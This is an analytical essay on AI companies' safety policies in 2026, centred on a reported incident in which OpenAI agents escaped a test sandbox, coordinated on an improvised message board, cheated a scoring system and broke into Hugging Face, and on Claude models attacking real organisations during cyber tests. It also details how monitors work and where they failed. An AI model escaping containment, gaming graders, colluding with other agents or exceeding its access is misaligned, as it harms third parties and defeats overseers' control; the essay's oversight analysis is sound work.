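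OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the company's official safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). It also summarises how OpenAI follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
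| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents, and models at Critical | Covers them "in some cases", for the risk that they evade oversight |
| A model at the highest level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No rule to halt development |
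| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it considers it necessary and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who manages changes | The Safety Advisory Group reviews them | The legal department oversees them, and the SSC sees important ones |

The most important difference is that the newer framework omits the older one's rule for halting development. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI copied the older definitions of the top level almost word for word but left out what the company must do when a model reaches it. The only explicit ban in the newer text is on deployment. The text also says that OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, so a lawyer could argue that development must stop if it is not.

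Not For Private Gain called the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. The criticism is fair for internal models and the halt rule, but not for every part. The newer framework sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, in line with California's law. It also includes harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 and still has no defined levels for it. OpenAI must also publish a record of important changes within 30 days.

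The critics also make the older framework sound firmer than it is. Under both frameworks, OpenAI decides when a model needs outside testing. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leaders choose its members and can act without it, though the board can reverse their decisions. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the competitor's.

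California's law gives companies a reason to promise less. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. As long as the framework covers the subjects the law requires, a company can avoid being penalized for breaking an ambitious rule by leaving that rule out. The cautious choice is to put the minimum in the required framework and everything else in a voluntary document.

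In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework called for. OpenAI disputed this and said that it had followed its framework. It published the separate legal framework three months later. The timing is consistent with OpenAI wanting to limit its legal exposure but does not prove it, because the company also had to satisfy European rules. The fine itself would not have been much of a worry. By August 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, according to The Next Web, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. A public finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

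OpenAI (2026) gave a simpler explanation, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. By this account OpenAI has withdrawn nothing, and it did continue to use the older framework. But under a future chief executive who wanted to drop the halt rule, the company could do so by revising a voluntary policy. The main obstacle would be the SSC, whose power to require safeguards comes from the agreements with the attorneys general, not from either framework.

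OpenAI has also fallen behind on updating the Preparedness Framework. It had promised to review the document at least once a year and expected to update it before any model reached Critical. By September 2026, the published version was 17 months old and did not mention the new corporate structure or the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Two weeks later, before finishing the new version, it placed a model at Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The revised text will show whether OpenAI keeps the halt rule now that it applies to one of the company's own models.

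## OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI's changes since July 2026 are a better test of how well its safety reforms last than its earlier reorganisations were. That month, AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training, added expensive monitoring and invited outsiders to examine its work. By early December, most of these measures were less than four months old.

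### The attack and the missed warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. It also turned off some safeguards to meastheir full ability. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI wrote that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents working on those tasks were especially likely to look for a way around them.

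OpenAI's agents shared what they found on a message board they had improvised inside an internal service for distributing software. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code.

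OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the software service. Staff discovered the next day that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, and rebuilt it.
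- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. OpenAI linked the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

The June alert is the most useful of these warnings for judging the reforms, because better detection would not have fixed what went wrong. The monitoring tool worked, and staff correctly identified the source two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, but they then let the test continue.

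Almost everything the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. But Greenblatt (2026) noted in a summary with the same title that OpenAI had limited the scope to 7 to 13 July. Those dates left out the weeks when staff missed the earlier signs.

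OpenAI described agents that were looking for the test's answers online. The investigators added that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, according to Greenblatt's summary. Hiding the answers better would therefore solve only part of the problem.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. Interviews would be particularly useful because they could explain why nobody stopped the test in June. Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing those processes separately.

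### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first contained the damage. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all work on the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same model family that was still running.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had also promised a public report, with the SSC overseeing the review. OpenAI kept that promise within about five weeks. Its other commitments have had more mixed results.

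| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 August | A pause of about two weeks in some reinforcement learning | Carried out, temporary |
| By 18 August | A hold on its largest planned training run | Carried out; restart date unclear |
| From 7 August | Monitoring that needs about 20% more computing power | Begun; METR has stress-tested a monitor |
| 18 August | A rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, with outside help | Promised |
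| 12 September | "Employee-like access" for outside evaluators | Not delivered; narrower pilots begun |
| 28 September | Draft guidelines for safety cases in training | Begun, by OpenAI's account |
| 16 November | Embedded assessors from four organisations | Begun |
| 18 November | A statement of controls from training to public release | In use, by OpenAI's account |

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first measures were to pause reinforcement learning on models it planned to deploy and to hold back much of its research on cybersecurity and on Astra, its next major model. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a good time to slow down".

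Stopping this work delayed OpenAI, which makes the pause more convincing than a new committee would have been. But a pause is temporary, and it is easiest to justify just after a widely discussed attack. OpenAI has since done very large-scale training. In November it arranged for METR to study what it called its largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may be the run it had paused.

There may also have been a second pause. On 29 September, 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after more cases of agents behaving unexpectedly. It is unclear whether this was a new decision or part of the earlier pause.

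Another change, the addition of a director to the OpenAI Foundation's board, would have happened without the attack because the agreement with California already required it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI, said the timing of Paul Christiano's appointment looked like a public relations move. The uproar may have influenced whom the board chose.

### Monitoring and the decision to stop

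OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models, but it was not running on the model mainly responsible for the attack. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. The new monitoring examines a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI now requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

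The extra 20 per cent is a substantial amount of computing power. If the monitoring shares hardware with the training, a run that would have taken ten weeks takes twelve. The commitment is also better designed than OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power to its Superalignment team, because the monitoring has to grow with the size of each run.

Monitoring will also be an obvious place to save money. Lower spending next year might mean that engineers had found a cheaper way to catch the same behaviour, or that OpenAI was checking less of it. Outsiders could tell which if the company published how many of its runs it monitored and how often the monitors caught planted examples of bad behaviour.

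A second system reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI estimated that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this check itself and already knew the details of the incident, as Uber did when it simulated the Tempe crash. In June, staff also did not act despite having two weeks' warning.

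The more valuable change is a new rule for the most serious kind of alert. If safety, security and research staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. During Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers instead asked worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger.

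The August report listed several unfinished tools under the heading "Changes made", including one for halting tests anywhere in the company. OpenAI appears to have built at least some of these tools by November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

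An automatic stop is harder to weaken over time than a rule that relies on someone's judgement. It also produces a record, so OpenAI could publish how many times the system stopped a run, how long each run stayed stopped and how often staff overrode the system.

### Safety cases and vetoes

The September guidelines would apply before and during a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. It called full safety cases, like those Aurora uses for its trucks, an "aspirational north star". That wording leaves OpenAI room to start or continue a run with something less rigorous.

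According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second member of staff must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. The SSC can see the documents, and leaders' performance reviews take account of how they handle safety cases and incidents. OpenAI said it was already implementing these recommendations.

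The dissenting report is a sensible response to June, when nobody seems to have had the job of arguing for a stop. The vetoes are harder to assess. All the reviewers work for the company, and two of the three posts include responsibility for research progress. As with the safety chief's veto at Cruise, the vetoes' value depends largely on whether anyone uses them when stopping would be expensive.

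Under the guidelines, developers should also make it easy to trace every later use of a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI needed this kind of tracing in July, when it took the company days to find the last running version of the model family involved in the attack.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in late July that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which was responsible for this work. OpenAI denied this, though it had divided the team's work among separate leaders. The Next Web reported that the company had described the change as streamlining before a possible share listing. The Financial Times and OpenAI seem to disagree mostly about what to call the reorganisation.

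The attack somewhat supports the argument that risk work belongs inside the teams that build the models. One team saw agents misbehaving in May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July. OpenAI concluded that handling such cases takes specialists from alignment, safety, security and training, so closer contact between them should help.

OpenAI also misjudged how capable its own model was, but this is not much of a reason to keep a separate team for forecasting risks. Preparedness still existed in May and June and did not prevent the mistake, so its later reorganisation was not the cause.

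There was no public sign of the rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December, more than three months after OpenAI promised it. Meanwhile, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public by November.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), reported that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

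The researchers dispute this. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside investigators during the work, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with people outside OpenAI, and believed that senior managers supported this. Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

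Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company with dangerous models has good reasons to control sensitive information, and safety staff can break legitimate rules. The researchers' complaint that nobody knew where the limits were is also plausible, since OpenAI had never handled an investigation like this one.

The effect on other employees may matter more than whether each dismissal was justified. The researchers worry that their colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) cites the dismissals as evidence that self-regulation is dangerous. Koch's organisation helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but something similar happened at Boeing, where fear of retaliation kept many employees from using the official reporting system.

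OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty with little effort by publishing clear rules for when safety staff may talk to outside evaluators, as the three researchers asked.

### The embedded assessors

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

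What arrived two months later was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a different task.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
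| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to help monitor and correct training |

The terms give the assessors some independence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report. Transluce can publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give the SSC an unredacted copy of the report, which could help a committee that has no known staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six for four months, with a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

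Transluce said its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such a model led the attack on Hugging Face, so the public part of the report will omit the category of model most relevant to the July incident.

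Goodfire is the weakest example of outside scrutiny because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme overall but considered it a retreat from Altman's pledge, and noted that OpenAI had only preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again.

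Limits on talking to staff are a more serious weakness. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to speak to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried by the October dismissals would have little reason to contact them.

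OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Korbak called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The coming year should show which description is fairer, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. They have not settled the details.

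### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its internal policies. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

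Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and over what period. It could include anything from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to an attack on another company. If OpenAI searched its old records more thoroughly after July, it would also have raised the total by finding incidents it had missed.

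The third allegation is obstruction. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court had ruled on any of these claims by early December.

In its August report, OpenAI gave a different account of the attack. It blamed "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and agents that kept working on them for a long time. It also said it discovered its involvement through its own alert and then told Hugging Face, whereas the state says OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem from Hugging Face. But OpenAI conceded that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner, which makes it harder to call anything after 27 June "unexpected".

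In its defense on obstruction, OpenAI can cite its technical report and the access it gave METR. But it made those disclosures voluntarily, on terms it negotiated, while a subpoena lets the state ask about things the company would rather not discuss. The case could therefore produce the best evidence yet about what happened in May and June. If California wins an injunction, a court could also make some of OpenAI's voluntary controls compulsory.

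### The first commercial tests

Five months is too short to show that a reform lasts. The safety gains in the coal mines Madsen studied took longer to fade, as did NASA's willingness to pay for its reforms after Challenger. OpenAI's controls would probably still be in place at this point even if they were going to decay later. California's investigation also gives the company a strong reason not to weaken them now.

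The period is long enough to show which promises OpenAI put into daily practice. By OpenAI's own account, the monitoring was in use within weeks. The employee-like access promised to assessors was reduced before any of them had started work, so it is better classed as a reform that was never fully adopted than as one that decayed.

Astra was the first commercial test of the reforms. OpenAI had paused work on it in August over its possible cyber capabilities, but had a version on the market by November. The release alone does not show that the reforms had weakened, because adequate safeguards would have justified it. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know what the SSC asked for, whether the monitoring ran throughout and whether anyone recommended a longer delay.

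Competition will make it harder to keep safety controls in place for later releases. In late November OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits and prove their safeguards work before exceeding those limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. OpenAI acknowledged that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, but it could also become a reason to drop expensive controls if rivals refuse to adopt them.

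OpenAI's planned share listing would add investors who can see the cost of monitoring more easily than the attacks it prevents. It would also legally require OpenAI to disclose important risks, which might reveal that a control had lapsed. Before the listing, Transluce's six weeks should end in January, and OpenAI will then have to decide how much access to grant assessors next, possibly after reading an unfavorable report.

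## Google, xAI and Anthropic: promises revised or withdrawn

OpenAI says it has withdrawn none of its safety promises. Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have each deleted an important promise from a published policy. The three promises that Elon Musk's company xAI made about its chatbot, Grok, are harder to track because outsiders can directly observe only one of them.

| | Google | xAI | Anthropic |
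|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff protests over a military contract | Grok's remarks about "white genocide" | None |
| Promise | Not to build AI for weapons | Publish Grok's prompts, review changes to them, monitor its answers around the clock | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| Start | June 2018 | May 2025 | September 2023 |
| End | February 2025 | No announced end | February 2026 |
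| Lifespan | Almost six years and eight months | Unclear | Two years and five months |
| Stated reason for the change | Global competition | None | Unclear thresholds, slow governments, safeguards that no company could build alone |

### Google's weapons pledge

Google developed AI to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. On 7 June Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and limited surveillance work. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions (Coldewey, 2018, *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons*).

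AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported that Google had said a week before the pledge that it would not renew its Maven contract, so the pledge did not end its part in the project. Google also kept the right to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. To show that the pledge changed later decisions, Google would have to name projects it turned down because of it.

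Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. The new principles call for "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* noted that the company had not acknowledged removing the ban.

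The executives' reason was about Google's rivals, not about AI weapons having become safer or the 2018 rule having worked badly. The company also faced less outside pressure because American AI developers no longer had to share test results that pointed to serious risks, according to Fortune (2025).

Google continued some of its other safety work after dropping the ban. On the same day, its AI lab, Google DeepMind, announced an update to its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks from advanced models. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for risks and manages them. It is less clear which internal review bodies remain, or whether they can still stop a project.

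Even a review body with all its old powers would now have a weaker rule to apply. In 2024 a reviewer could have rejected a weapons project by citing the ban, but today would have to argue that its human oversight was inadequate or that it conflicted with international law. The cable-car company's written promise could be weakened in the same way.

### xAI's promises about Grok

For several hours in May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question), which had bypassed the company's review process. In a response printed by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers 24 hours a day.

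This was at least the second such failure. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI did not explain how someone got such extensive access to the prompt or why nobody noticed at first. Without that explanation, outsiders could not judge whether another check would help.

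Grok failed again in July, when it posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler. xAI apologised and said a faulty code update had been active for 16 hours. xAI had at least partly kept its promise to publish prompts, since people could see on GitHub that it had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Publication helped outsiders find a possible cause, but it did not prevent the posts, which xAI traced to code outside the main prompt.

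The other two promises look weaker. Sixteen hours is a long time for a round-the-clock team to leave a fault uncorrected, so the team either missed the posts, lacked the authority to act or was not fully in place. Someone may have bypassed the review again, or reviewers may have approved the change, in which case xAI would have kept its promise without making Grok safer.

In early 2026 Grok produced sexualised images of real people at users' request. This is weak evidence about the first two promises, because reviewing changes to a prompt does not limit what an image tool can do. It is more relevant to the monitoring team, whose job was to catch bad answers that automated systems had missed. Of the three promises, only publication has good evidence behind it.

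### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, though no incident had prompted it. The policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

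The policy led to at least one costly safeguard. Anthropic built classifiers, models that screen questions and answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated them in May 2025 as part of its third safety level. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes a roadmap of public safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models.

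Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models existed before they ended. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. For example, a RAND report had called the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

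The company also argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" (Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause just as it was becoming more likely to matter. Two weeks earlier, the company had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic says openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

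Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In April the company added a sentence to the policy saying it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That clarified the policy but did not restore the commitment, since any company is free to pause.

### The break-ins by Claude models

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the tests. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected by mistake.

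Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

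Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic changed its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which it had found while gathering transcripts for METR.

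Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists most of the changes that followed.

| Change | Status, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| Stop cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August with new controls |
| Pause higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August; some environments still paused |
| Block attempts to escape a test, as they happen | In use for internal tests and higher-risk training |
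| Make outside testers check isolation, set clear limits and monitor runs | Anthropic asked every partner working with less restricted models to commit to this |
| Let METR investigate the break-ins | Agreed by 9 September, initially for eight weeks |

Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution. This is a sensible precaution after what OpenAI's agents did with unsolved tasks.

The blocking system matters more than the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards. When Anthropic tested both on the known incidents, the blocking system reliably caught the behaviour, but the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Newer models still need containment. In a re-creation of that attack, two later models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for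 Mythos 5.

Anthropic had done expensive safety work earlier in the year, although no public failure had forced it to. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it largely overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened. Staff had also dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert.

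Anthropic paused parts of its work several times in the six months after it deleted its commitment to pause. This supports its claim that it would still slow down when it saw a reason to. But each pause was partial, and Anthropic alone decided when to start and end them.

### METR on the August risk report

Anthropic replaced a promise to stop with a promise to disclose, so the accuracy of its risk reports now matters a great deal. The company published its second report in August 2026. METR reviewed the section on AI speeding up AI research and compared the public version with a fuller private one.

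The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's progress significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic had some reason for caution, because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers of the public report could not see how close to two the estimate was.

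The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though Cotra thought it had probably already done so.

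METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. But in the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

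Greater access seems to have made the evidence harder to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. In the deeper assessment, METR could at least disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, so readers know what kind of evidence they are missing.

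### Openly withdrawn or quietly unmet

When a company withdraws a promise openly, employees, customers and lawmakers know that the protection has ended, and when. They can dispute the reasons, as Anthropic's critics did, or press for a law to replace it. But rivals may follow, since a prominent company has said the promise was too burdensome to keep alone.

An unmet promise can do more harm than a withdrawn one because people go on relying on it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. The company then revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The written policy remained in place during those months, so anyone who judged Anthropic by it would have thought the safeguard stronger than it was.

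Anthropic did not choose that gap, and the company reported it. Outsiders do not know whether there was a gap with xAI's monitoring team. Judging companies only by the promises they retract would reward silence, because a company that says nothing avoids the criticism that Google and Anthropic received.

### When a revision is learning

The strongest argument for revising a safety policy is that the company wrote it before understanding the problem. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and others could not provide the safety margin the policy called for. Keeping such a rule unchanged might encourage staff to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose. The ambiguous biology results exposed a similar problem, since a rule that depends on a clear measurement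 does not work well without one.

Some of Anthropic's later revisions also strengthened its oversight. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request outside review of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of the reports but now thinks they reveal much that the company did not have to disclose. He also found some of the new information "rather alarming".

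Other changes look more like decay. Anthropic had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the 2024 revision extended the interval to six months. The company said this would prevent rushed tests, which is reasonable, but models can improve a great deal in six months. In May 2025, the month it activated its third safety level, Anthropic also made that level's security standard easier to meet by excluding more kinds of insider threat.

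Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is harder to classify. The company learned that governments would not coordinate as it had hoped in 2023, and that no single company could achieve some safeguards alone. But the promise was meant for cases where safeguards could not keep up, so finding that they might not is a weak reason to drop it. A stronger argument is that keeping the promise could increase the danger if a pause would only give the lead to less careful companies. Nobody has tested that argument, and Anthropic, which makes it, also benefits commercially from continuing.

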